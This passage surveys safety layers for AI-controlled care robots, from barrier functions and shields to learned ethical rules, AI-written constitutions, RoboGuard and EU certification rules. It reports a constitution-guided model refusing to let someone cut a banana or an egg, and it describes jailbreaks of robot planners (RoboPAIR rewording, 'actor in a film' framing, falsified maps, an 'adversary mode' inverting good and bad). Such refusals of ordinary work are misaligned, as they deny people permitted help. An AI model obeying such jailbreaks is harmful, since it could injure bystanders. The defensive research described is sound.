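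*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA model's own internal computation to avoid moving obstacles. Its filter, KNOWS, reads one attention head, a part of the network that assigns weights to regions of the image. The most heavily weighted object is usually the one the arm is heading for, so the filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions 20 times a second. With moving obstacles, the collision rate averaged over four groups of tasks was 76% without a filter, 71% with a simpler filter that recorded the obstacle's position only at the start, and 27% with KNOWS. With stationary obstacles, the simpler filter did somewhat better than KNOWS (21% against 27%), because the researchers had told it which object was the obstacle.

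Park and colleagues call their barrier function a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate, because they merged two mathematical conditions into one weaker condition. A more important limitation for ethics is that KNOWS exempts whatever the arm is heading for, since the robot could never pick anything up otherwise. In the RoboHarm test, where the robot was told to stab a doll, a filter like KNOWS would have stopped guarding the doll because it was the target. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter similarly removes the objects named in the task from its map. These layers therefore protect bystanders from accidents, but not the victim of a harmful instruction.

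### Turning meaning into limits

*CRA* (2026) observes that geometric filters offer rigorous guarantees but usually don't distinguish objects by risk. A filter that keeps a robot the same distance from a chair as from Mia will either keep it too far from the chair or let it get too close to Mia. Several groups therefore use a learned model to set the limits.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to infer which constraints matter in a scene, and enforces them with barrier functions. One such constraint might forbid a robot arm from carrying a full cup over a laptop. A proof can show that the arm obeys the inferred constraints, but not that the model inferred the right ones.

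In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) let people state a robot's constraints in everyday language. A nurse might tell a delivery robot, "be quiet around the patient's bed". A language model turns the sentence into a form with five fields: the type of limit, the object, a minimum distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. Perception software then finds the bed, and a filter enforces the limits. GPT-4o, the language model in their tests, filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot followed its instructions in 93% to 100% of trials, depending on the type of instruction. With a filter based on geometry alone, the figure ranged from 0% to 80%. Each instruction had only five trials, and the simulated sensors had no noise.

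The form improves interpretability because the nurse can read it before the robot moves and change 0.25 m to 1 m. It also shows what the translation left out. The form has no field for noise, so "quiet" can only become "slow" or "far away", and a robot that moved slowly past the bed while playing a loud message would comply with the form.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes AlphaAdj, a system that limits how much harm the learned model can do. A vision-language model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a wheeled robot should yield to whatever is ahead. The rating changes a, which sets how fast the robot may approach, but not the distance d. In the one-dimensional example, reducing a from 2 to 1 per second would halve the speed limit to 0.3 m/s.

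If the vision-language model misclassifies a person as furniture, the robot approaches faster but must still stay outside d, so the proof doesn't depend on the model classifying people correctly. A cap based only on distance and speed also limits a, and the robot falls back on this cap if the latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old.

In matched simulated scenes, the robot left 1.546 m around a person and 1.141 m around a harmless object in the same place, while filters based on geometry alone left the same margin for both. The scores were less impressive: 0.357 for a cardboard box, 0.513 for a person and 0.553 for a hospital bed. Chen and Chandra consider the bed's high score reasonable because it can move, but it would make the robot yield more to an empty bed than to a patient, which few nurses would want. On five pairs of images, the larger model GPT-5.6 separated people from objects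 by an average of 0.80, compared with 0.14, but it was too slow to run live.

The extra margin helped when people moved. With the geometry-only filter, the robot hit a person who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while with AlphaAdj it avoided collisions at up to 0.85 m/s. Chen and Chandra's barrier condition has no term for the person's movement, so its proof covers only stationary obstacles. AlphaAdj's success with moving people is an experimental result.

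*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi et al., 2026) addresses hazards that do not exist yet, such as a fixture about to fall. A vision-language model predicts what will happen and when, and a motion model turns this prediction into a path for the object. Conformal prediction, which chooses thresholds from past cases, then adds a margin for errors in the object's position. A simulated four-legged robot stayed safe in 99.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only the current positions of obstacles. That filter is a weak baseline for a test about future hazards, but its result shows that a correct barrier function helps little if the danger is missing from its inputs. The margin also provides only a statistical guarantee, which can fail if real objects fall differently from those in the calibration data.

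The table sets out what these filters take from a learned model and what their designers can prove.

| Filter | Taken from a learned model | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The name and location of one obstacle | The gripper misses the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | The name and location of one hazard | The guarded parts of the arm miss a stationary hazard if its shape and position are exact |
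| Wilkinson and colleagues | The locations of the objects to exempt | The arm and the held object miss everything on the map if the map understates nothing |
| Park and colleagues | Object outlines and the current target | No formal certificate |
| Feng and colleagues | The limits and the location of the objects they concern | No formal guarantee of continued safety |
| Chen and Chandra | A caution score | The robot misses stationary obstacles whatever the score, if their positions are correct |
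| Kim and colleagues | Predicted events or movements | A statistical bound on position errors, and a backup manoeuvre that stays clear within it |

No row in the table contains a proof that the robot treats anyone decently. Even the filters that use semantic information convert it into distances, speeds and positions before enforcing anything. That works for keeping a hot cup away from a child, but keeping a minimum distance cannot stop a robot from humiliating a patient.

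### Shields and backup controllers

*Shielding* applies a similar idea to rules about separate steps. An engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states, and a program finds the states from which the robot can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield then blocks any action that would take the robot outside those states. For example, a robot on a grid might need two squares to stop from full speed. If it entered the square next to Mia's bed at full speed, it would not yet have broken a rule, but it could no longer avoid a collision, so the shield blocks that move. As with the e-pucks' 5 by 5 arena, a proof about the grid may not hold on the ward.

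A designer can also pair the learned controller with a simple *backup controller*, such as one that only brakes. Before the robot carries out each command, a monitor checks whether it could still brake in time afterwards, and switches to the backup if it couldn't. A robot that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If the monitor checks 20 times a second, the robot can travel another 5 cm between checks, so the monitor must switch while at least 0.30 m remains. The proof that the robot will stop in time holds whatever the learned controller does, as long as the brakes, the monitor and the distance measurement work.

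To find its backup, Feng and colleagues' filter simulates 50 possible sequences of future commands at a time and keeps the one that stays furthest from breaking a limit. If the planned command is too risky, the robot switches to that sequence. Feng and colleagues state that continued safety is "not formally guaranteed" because the filter tries only some of the possible sequences and looks only a short way ahead. They found the filter reliable in practice, since a slow wheeled robot can nearly always stop within a few steps.

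Designers also have to choose what the robot does when no command satisfies every limit. Park and colleagues' filter triggers an emergency stop. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the VLA model's original command and records that it has done so, which removes the protection when the robot is closest to danger. They acknowledge this and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. A hospital should ask about this case before buying, because a supplier could truthfully advertise either filter as a layer based on control barrier functions.

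### When the barrier is learned too

Nobody can write down a distance for "the cocoa is about to spill", but a network could learn one from recordings of spills. In a *learned barrier function*, the network's output replaces the hand-written h. To support a proof, this output must be negative in every unsafe state, and in every state where it is not negative, the robot must have a command that keeps the output from falling too fast. For a small network with physical inputs, a verifier can sometimes check these conditions over the whole input range.

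Good accuracy on test cases is not enough to restore the guarantee. Suppose the true barrier is x − 0.5 and the learned function is never wrong by more than 10 cm, but has a constant value of 0.05 between 0.55 m and 0.45 m. Driving forward in that range doesn't change the learned value, so the layer detects no decrease and lets the robot cross the 0.5 m line at any speed.

In a *latent-space filter*, a network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how each command would change them, and the filter checks these predictions for dangerous outcomes. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such filters can enforce constraints that nobody can write as a formula. But the robot's safety then depends on the learned model's accuracy, so the filter offers no independent geometric guarantee in unfamiliar situations. If the compression discards the steam above Mia's cup, a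 cool drink and a scalding one produce the same list of numbers, and the filter must treat them alike.

A learned barrier therefore brings back the original problem in a different component. It may still be worth using, since a filter that prevents most spills is better than a proof that doesn't cover them. A designer can keep a hand-written collision barrier underneath it, so that an error in the learned barrier doesn't remove the protection against hitting people.

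### Unfamiliar states

A safety layer changes where the robot goes and may take it to places the learned controller wasn't trained on. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA model's training data. At those heights, the model could behave erratically and fail to return to its task. The layer itself causes this distribution shift, so it can happen even when the room exactly matches the training rooms.

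In one series of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the filter changed about a quarter of all commands. The VLA model produced its commands in batches of ten and received no information about the corrections until the next batch, so it continued with a plan that the arm was no longer following. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the VLA model repeatedly tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented the arm from touching.

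On average, the filters did not stop the robots from completing their tasks. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests on SafeLIBERO, overall task success barely changed, from 60.00% to 61.62%, although the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but didn't finish its task rose from 1.50% to 21.94%. Many episodes that would have ended in both a collision and a failed task now ended only in a failed task. Success did fall on some kinds of task. On the longest tasks, with full movement, AEGIS reduced it from 54.3% to 46.3%. In tests that varied the object to pick up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced it from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share of tasks completed without a collision nearly doubled.

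Hu and colleagues recommend adding the unfamiliar states to the training data, and *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes diverse demonstrations for robots that will run with safety filters. In the meantime, a hospital can't combine a failure rate for the VLA model alone with a proof about the safety layer. It would have to test the two together, and test them again if the supplier changes either one.

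### When stopping does harm

Barrier functions express what a robot must never do, and a robot can usually meet such requirements by doing nothing. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies every barrier condition above, as long as nobody walks into it. A barrier function does not ensure that the robot fulfills a duty such as bringing Mia a drink before noon. Feng and colleagues report that their robot sometimes froze because the software had made the forbidden area too large. They counted this as a timeout in their tests, but on a ward it might mean that a patient's medicine doesn't arrive.

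Stopping can also cause an injury directly. If a robot lifting a woman out of bed stops halfway, it leaves her hanging above the floor. Its joints are still, it touches nothing it shouldn't, and every barrier value stays constant while her pain gets worse. A robot carrying an open mug can also cause harm by braking suddenly. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the liquid by about 11 degrees and raises it by about 8 mm at the front of a mug 8 cm wide, which is enough to spill cocoa from a full mug onto a child in front of the robot.

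Strict limits on distance can also forbid the right action. A care robot has to touch people to wash or lift them, and it may have to bump into someone to prevent a worse fall. Agarwal and Raghunathan restrict their filter to objects the robot has no reason to touch, and note that tasks that require contact with a hazard need other kinds of constraint.

A designer can choose a better backup than stopping, such as lowering the patient slowly onto the mattress. That manoeuvre needs its own proof, including a check that nobody has put a hand or a tray on it. If somebody has, the robot must either keep holding the patient or lower her onto the obstruction. A barrier function can enforce either choice, but a person has to decide beforehand which harm is worse.

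## Can the ethical knowledge be learned as explicit rules?

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule. A nurse may be unable to write down when a robot should accept a patient's refusal, but she can usually tell whether the robot was right to accept it in a particular case. A learned filter stores what it learns from such judgements in the weights of a network. Some researchers instead use the judgements, or a language model's general knowledge, to produce explicit rules that people can read and correct. If the rules are precise enough, a computer can check them too.

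### Rules from a handful of cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program receives examples of right and wrong choices and searches for rules that cover all the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) discusses one of the Andersons' cases. A doctor has prescribed a medicine that will make a patient slightly more comfortable if he takes it at a set time. A machine reminds him to take it, but he doesn't want to. The Andersons, following two biomedical ethicists, conclude that the machine should not notify the person who oversees his care.

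Three duties bear on the choice: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Hooker and Kim, who criticize the method, illustrate it with the scores in the first two rows below. The last row gives the difference between those two rows.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
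|---|---|---|---|
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | +4 |

The program in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) learns from such differences. Its rules set a minimum difference for each duty, and one action counts as preferable to another if its differences meet all the minimums. The program starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises them until no wrong choice qualifies. Here the right choice has differences of 0, −2 and +4, and the wrong choice has 0, +2 and −4. Raising the minimum for autonomy from −4 to −3 excludes the wrong choice and keeps the right one. After this one case, the rule is that an action is preferable if it is no more than 3 points worse than the alternative for the patient's autonomy.

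Suppose an ethicist adds a case in which missing the dose would seriously harm the patient, and judges that the machine should notify. Notifying is now 4 points better at avoiding harm, 2 points better at doing good and 4 points worse for autonomy. The existing rule gets this case wrong, so the program needs two clauses. An action is preferable if it meets either of them:

- It is no more than 3 points worse at avoiding harm and no more than 3 points worse for autonomy.
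- It is at least 1 point better at avoiding harm.

This rule gives the right answer in both cases but contradicts itself in a case between them. If the missed dose would do only moderate harm, notifying might be 2 points better at avoiding harm and 4 points worse for autonomy. Notifying qualifies because it avoids more harm. Not notifying also qualifies, because it is only 2 points worse on harm and is better for autonomy. The rule therefore ranks each option above the other, and an ethicist would have to judge a third case to resolve the conflict.

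Anderson and Anderson's rule for when a car should take over from its driver has the same kind of gap. A program learned the rule from six cases and five duties. One clause prefers any action that does better at staying in the lane, with no other condition. Another prefers any action that does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If the car must leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian, the rule treats swerving and driving on as tied. The paper doesn't mention this tie, though it says that six cases can't cover every interaction and that more cases would refine the rule. A person can find the tie by hand, and a computer could find all the others by trying every combination of scores, but nobody can check DistilBERT this way.

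### Applying a learned principle

An earlier program, MedEthEx, advised health workers whose patients had refused a treatment. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) limited it to two options, accepting the refusal or trying again to change the patient's mind. The program used three levels of preventable harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy, so only 18 cases are possible. It learned its principle from four of them. According to Hooker and Kim, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or cause the patient to lose a large benefit.

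One of the four training cases concerns a man who refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of a long-standing religious belief. His decision is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it. If he refused because of a passing irrational fear, the worker should try again. Checked by hand against all 18 cases, the principle recommends challenging the patient's decision in seven and accepting it in 11. The Andersons write in Scientific American that they also gave a robot a principle for deciding how often to remind a patient to take a medicine.

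A robot with such a principle can name the clause that decided the matter, which is a much better reason than a risk score. GenEth also keeps a record of the cases behind each clause, so a nurse who objects can find the judgement she disagrees with. But the principle takes scores as input. In MedEthEx, the program calculated them from a health worker's answers to questions about the patient. A robot alone at a bedside would need a trained model to tell religious conviction from fear, and the reasons for that model's answer would still be hard to read.

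Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%). About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists had worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 answers (85%). The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, the subject of MedEthEx, although a majority agreed with the program on every question.

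Hooker and Kim object that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, and that the method can't settle cases where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions in disputed cases, but for a robot, doing nothing when a patient refuses his medicine is also a decision. Hooker and Kim's other main argument is weaker. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to benefit 10,000 shareholders, and claim that the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it. That would be true if the system added up its scores, but Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules partly because adding up weighted duties was inadequate. A clause can set a minimum for autonomy that no benefit to shareholders can offset.

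Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that facts about what people judge to be right cannot by themselves establish what is right. They would take the principles from ethical theory and use machine learning only to supply facts. One of their principles requires that a person's reasons for an action would still work if everybody with those reasons acted the same way. Hooker and Kim's example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren to be on time for appointments. If all drivers did this, the city would crack down and nobody would get away with it. But the wording of the reason can change the result. "I am late to meet my boss" is rare enough to pass, so Hooker and Kim insist on the most general wording that is still true of the driver. The objection that people's judgements cannot by themselves establish what is right applies just as much to ETHICS and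 Delphi, whose judgements also come from people. With explicit rules, critics can at least see which judgement to dispute.

### Rules written by a language model

A few cases and duties may be enough for one dilemma, but a robot on a ward would face thousands. For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write the rules. They started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then invented situations for the new picture and wrote good and bad instructions for each, along with rules against the bad ones. After the generator added a chainsaw to a table, the vision-language model wrote the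 rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

The researchers also generated scenarios from hospital injury reports, and the same process can turn these scenarios into rules. The robot constitutions they tested contained only rules from images, but these also helped with questions based on the injury reports. One constitution raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on those questions from 89.7% to 94.7%.

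To turn thousands of rules into a constitution, a program goes through the list and adds only rules that the constitution doesn't already cover and that create no ethical conflict. A language model then amends the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which following a rule would be wrong and writing an amendment to deal with it. For example, a robot that strictly followed Asimov's law against injuring humans might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

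Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on the first ASIMOV benchmark, the predecessor of the ones Google DeepMind released later. They measured how often the model's verdict on an instruction matched the human label. In normal mode, they gave the model only the constitution. In adversary mode, they also told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey the constitution.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
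|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is far above the 58.6% without a constitution, but most of that gap comes from adversary mode, where a model without a constitution is given only the instruction to be bad. In normal mode, the best constitution added only 4.1 percentage points, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, nearly as much as the 128 amended rules. So in ordinary use, most of the ethical knowledge comes from the model. The long constitution's main benefit is that it works better when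 somebody has corrupted the model's values.

The 84.3% is probably also a little too high, because it is the best of 339 results on the same questions. A hospital would need to test its chosen constitution on new questions. Like Delphi's accuracy, the figure combines misses with false alarms.

### Who interprets the words?

The constitution with the highest average score has nearly 300,000 characters, or about 50,000 words, and a nurse would need more than three hours to read it. Sermanet and colleagues point to a better compromise, which has 32 rules and 12,545 characters and scored 82.3%. At that length, people can review the rules and remove bad ones. One generated rule, that the robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, would be a nuisance in most homes but might suit some hospitals.

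People can read a rule and still not understand how a model applies it. In a live demonstration, the researchers asked a model with a constitution whether someone could cut a banana with a knife. The model refused, citing a rule about fragile items. It also refused to let anyone cut an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. Both rules were clear, but no reader would have predicted the banana refusal from them. Readers can't tell from the model's weights how it determines what counts as fragile.

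The model also gives a reason for its verdict and the number of the rule it marks as broken. This helps a nurse contest the verdict, but like any reasoning a language model writes, the text may not describe how the model reached it. The model may have reached its verdict because of the knife and found the rule about fragile items afterwards. An engineer can test this by deleting the rule and asking again.

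A constitution also doesn't provide a formal guarantee. Sermanet and colleagues write that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees. A proof would need a condition that a computer could apply to a plan without interpreting any words.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write such conditions and a conventional algorithm to enforce them. The conditions are in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

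Suppose a hospital wants a robot never to enter a room while the patient is undressed. For room 4, an engineer could write:

□(undressed(room 4) → ¬enter(room 4))

One explicit rule is that, at every moment, if the patient in room 4 is undressed, the robot does not enter. Writing this rule as a formula makes it easier to notice that a robot already in the room when the patient starts to undress can stay and watch without breaking it. Replacing "enter" with "be in" would not quite work, since the robot would break the rule the moment she took off her gown, before it had time to leave. The hospital would have to add a requirement to leave within, say, ten seconds.

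In RoboGuard, the formulas can refer only to the robot's possible actions, such as going to a particular room, so they can't contain "undressed". The robot keeps a map of the places and objects it knows about, and RoboGuard's language model reads this map together with the hospital's rules. If the map records that the patient in room 4 is undressed, the model should write:

□¬goto(room 4)

When the map changes, the language model writes a new formula. The logic no longer includes the condition "while", so the language model has to apply that condition.

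The algorithm then turns the formula into a small machine with two states, "no violation" and "violation", and reads the robot's plan one action at a time. A plan to go to the corridor and then to room 4 ends in "violation", so RoboGuard rejects it. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that whatever the planner proposes, the plan that comes out satisfies the formula. For the privacy rule, the proof covers one step out of five:

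| Step | Who or what performs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | Hospital staff | A human decision |
| Record that the patient is undressed | Cameras and perception software | Trusted |
| Write the formula for room 4 | Language model | Trusted |
| Check the plan against the formula | Conventional algorithm | Proved |
| Go only where the plan says | Navigation software and motors | Trusted |

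Recording whether the patient is undressed is a particular problem for privacy, because a robot in the corridor has to look in to find out. A safer rule would keep the robot out until a nurse or the patient says it may enter. This would cause more false alarms, but the robot would rely on a spoken "yes" instead of judging camera images.

RoboGuard's published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety formula alone, although the researchers describe it as following the original plan as closely as safety allows. If the formula only forbids actions, a robot can satisfy it by standing still, just as it can with a barrier function.

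### Testing RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They then tried to make a wheeled robot do seven harmful things, such as secretly watching a person, blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. They used ten wordings of each request and three types of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per kind of attack. GPT-4o was both the robot's planner and the language model that wrote the formulas.

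Without RoboGuard, the planner complied with direct requests for harmful behaviour only 1.3% of the time. RoboPAIR, a program that keeps rewording a request until a robot's language model complies, raised the share of unsafe plans that went ahead to 92.3%. RoboGuard reduced that share to 2.3%. An attacker who could see the robot's map and RoboGuard's formulas still succeeded in 5.2% of trials.

RoboGuard resists attacks largely because the model that writes the formulas never receives the user's instructions. An attacker can manipulate the planner by telling it that it is an actor in a film, but that prompt doesn't reach the other model. The formula-writing model does take the map as input, so someone who could falsify the map could still cause it to write the wrong formulas.

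The theorem held in every failure. The algorithm enforces whatever formula it receives, so the researchers attribute the failures to wrong or missing formulas. The model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In tests set in an office building, the attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step in writing before producing its formulas, and 12.8% when it didn't. The same proof applied to both versions, so a supplier could advertise the worse one with the same guarantee.

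On a physical robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, all of which succeeded without it. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, and the 35 requests covered only seven behaviours, each worded five ways. The robot also completed every safe task, but there were only ten, mostly finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. These tasks provide little evidence about false alarms on a ward, where a robot has good reasons to approach people and enter their rooms.

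*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, calls the enforcement of formal specifications one of the most rigorous defences and describes two alternatives. In the first, SAFER, one language model adds safety checks to the robot's plan and another scores the result. SAFER can cover norms that nobody has managed to write in logic, but because a language model makes the final judgement, it has no step that can be proved correct, as RoboGuard's algorithm can. Systems of the second kind calculate in advance which states a robot can reach, and reject plans that would take it outside a safe set. They can handle speed and braking distance, for which Ravichandran and colleagues concede their temporal logic may be unsuitable.

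### Rigidity and amendments

Designers turned to learning because no list of rules could cover every situation in a home or a hospital ward, so learning explicit rules may seem to bring back the same problem. A learned rule can refer only to features that somebody has supplied. For example, if a patient has promised his daughter that he will take his medicine, the rule about reminders can't take the promise into account, because promises aren't one of those features.

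Supporters can reply that people can amend the rules as new cases come up. If an ethicist using GenEth enters two refusals with identical scores but judges that the machine should notify in only one of them, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to say what distinguishes the cases. She might add a duty to support promises, or a finer scale for an existing duty. In the driving example, a case with a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind led to a wider scale for harm to people. After each change, the program relearns the rule from all the cases, so a correction for one patient can't reverse the verdict on an earlier one without anyone noticing.

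Constitutions in ordinary language have no such safeguard. In the ASIMOV tests, ten rounds of amendments improved many constitutions but lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. A sensible-sounding amendment can therefore make a robot's judgement worse, so a hospital would have to rerun its tests after every change. Amendments also depend on somebody noticing a problem. A language model can predict some exceptions, but it may miss the same problems as the people whose writing it was trained on.

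The wording of a rule largely determines how rigid it is. "Treat patients with respect" can cover quiet contempt, which its writers may never have considered, because a neural network interprets the rule. The formula □¬goto(room 4) forbids only going to room 4, and the algorithm applies it the same way every time. Broader wording makes a rule more flexible but leaves more of the decision to the network. A hospital could use formulas for a few firm prohibitions and a constitution for the rest, provided the constitution can block further actions but never override a formula.

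Someone also has to control who may make amendments. If a robot accepts "she doesn't mind" from anybody as an exception to the privacy rule, an intruder can get around the rule by saying it, without a jailbreak. Sermanet and colleagues suggest regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the robot's constitution with that of the official version on a trusted server. This would detect tampering with the text, but not an official amendment that nobody had tested.

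## What evidence do regulators and standards bodies accept?

Before selling a care robot in the European Union, a manufacturer must declare that the robot meets legal safety requirements. The usual evidence for this declaration comes from procedures designed for machines without learned components. A conventional safety function, such as a switch that stops a saw when someone opens its guard, does one narrow job, and engineers understand every part of it. A learned filter is hard to assess with these procedures, so lawmakers and standards committees are writing new rules.

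### How engineers certify a safety function

Certification starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a machine could injure someone and then decide how reliable each protective function must be. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for safety controls on machines, bases the required reliability on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. The robot that brings Mia her cocoa could scald her seriously, it hands her a drink a few times a day, and she is three and can't dodge. These factors lead to performance level d, the second highest of five, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

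Suppose a simple circuit keeps the gripper closed when a thermometer reads too high, and this type of thermometer fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. One thermometer isn't reliable enough, so the engineer fits two, and the robot compares them once a day and stops if they disagree. Both would have to fail on the same day, which would happen about once in 400 million hours if the failures were independent. They aren't quite, because one spill could ruin both. The standard's simplified method assumes that 2% of failures affect both thermometers at once, provided the designer has taken enough precautions from a list. That gives one dangerous failure in about five million hours, which meets the requirement.

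Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. Certifiers instead check how it was developed. Developers must trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code, and then to tests. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lists suitable techniques for each of its four levels. The 2010 edition includes artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults, but advises against it above the lowest level.

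Using a trained model doesn't complicate the hazard analysis, since scalding Mia is a hazard whatever decides to hand over the cup. The later steps are harder. No single weight in a network corresponds to the requirement "recognise children under five", so an engineer can't trace the requirement through the design. Adding a second copy of the network doesn't help, because it will overlook the same child in the same image, and a different network trained on the same labels may well overlook the child too.

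Testing can't easily fill the gap. By the rule of three, showing level d through trials alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot or nearly seven for 50. "Failure" also means something different for a network. It may be working exactly as its developers trained it when it mistakes Mia for an adult, whereas a thermometer that reads too low is broken.

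### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The author divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Proofs, test results and operating limits can therefore support the same conclusion. For the claim that the robot won't scald a small child on Mia's ward, the argument might look like this:

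| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gripper stays closed if the program registers a small child and a reading above 48 °C | A proof about the control program |
| The thermometers read at most 2 °C too low | Calibration records and the failure rate above |
| The network recognises small children | 3,000 trials without a miss |
| Conditions in use resemble those in the trials | Operating limits: this ward only, with the lights on |

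Suppose the robot is about to hand a small child an overheated drink 200 times a year. The pair of thermometers should fail dangerously about once in 570 years. The trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the network misses at most one child in 1,000, so the safety case can't rule out a scalding drink every five years. Lowering that bound to the thermometers' rate would take about 340,000 trials. A designer may therefore apply the 48 °C limit to everyone. Adults would get lukewarm tea, but the safety argument would no longer depend on recognising children.

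People who write safety cases can also fool themselves. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A supplier that wants to sell a robot may make the same assumption about it, so a hospital should have an outsider look for weaknesses in the safety case.

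### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for the military or police, so it wouldn't cover an armed drone like the one in Arkin's simulation.

Manufacturers of most machines can assess their own products. The EU machinery regulation makes an exception for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems built into a machine. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that these need assessment by a third party, known as a notified body. By contrast, the maker of a conventional device that detects people can assess it without a notified body if the design follows recognised standards that cover all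 the relevant requirements.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A supplier could argue that a filter stops evolving once its training ends, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets the phrase to include behaviour learned during training. Intertek has a commercial interest in wider testing, but its interpretation is sensible because a network with fixed weights is just as hard to trace as one that keeps learning.

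Control systems covered by the rules on self-evolving behaviour must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the robot at all times. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. This resembles Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box, but the records serve only to show compliance when a national authority requests them, and the rule gives an injured patient no access to them. A separate log must show for five years which versions of the safety software were installed, but an investigator would need a copy of the old model itself to rerun an accident.

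The regulation also contains a limited duty to explain. Where relevant, a robot of this kind must communicate to its operators "what it is going to do and why". Operators are the people who run, clean, move or repair the machine, so the duty covers the nurse but not Mia. The message must be comprehensible, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require it to match the network's actual computation. A robot could therefore probably comply by saying "The cup is too hot" even if its filter had responded to the cup being red.

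These provisions state that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, but they don't set a required failure rate. Nobody can promise that a learned filter on an open ward will meet this requirement. A general principle softens it by saying that if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. The notified body then has to judge whether a filter that misses one child in 1,000 is close enough.

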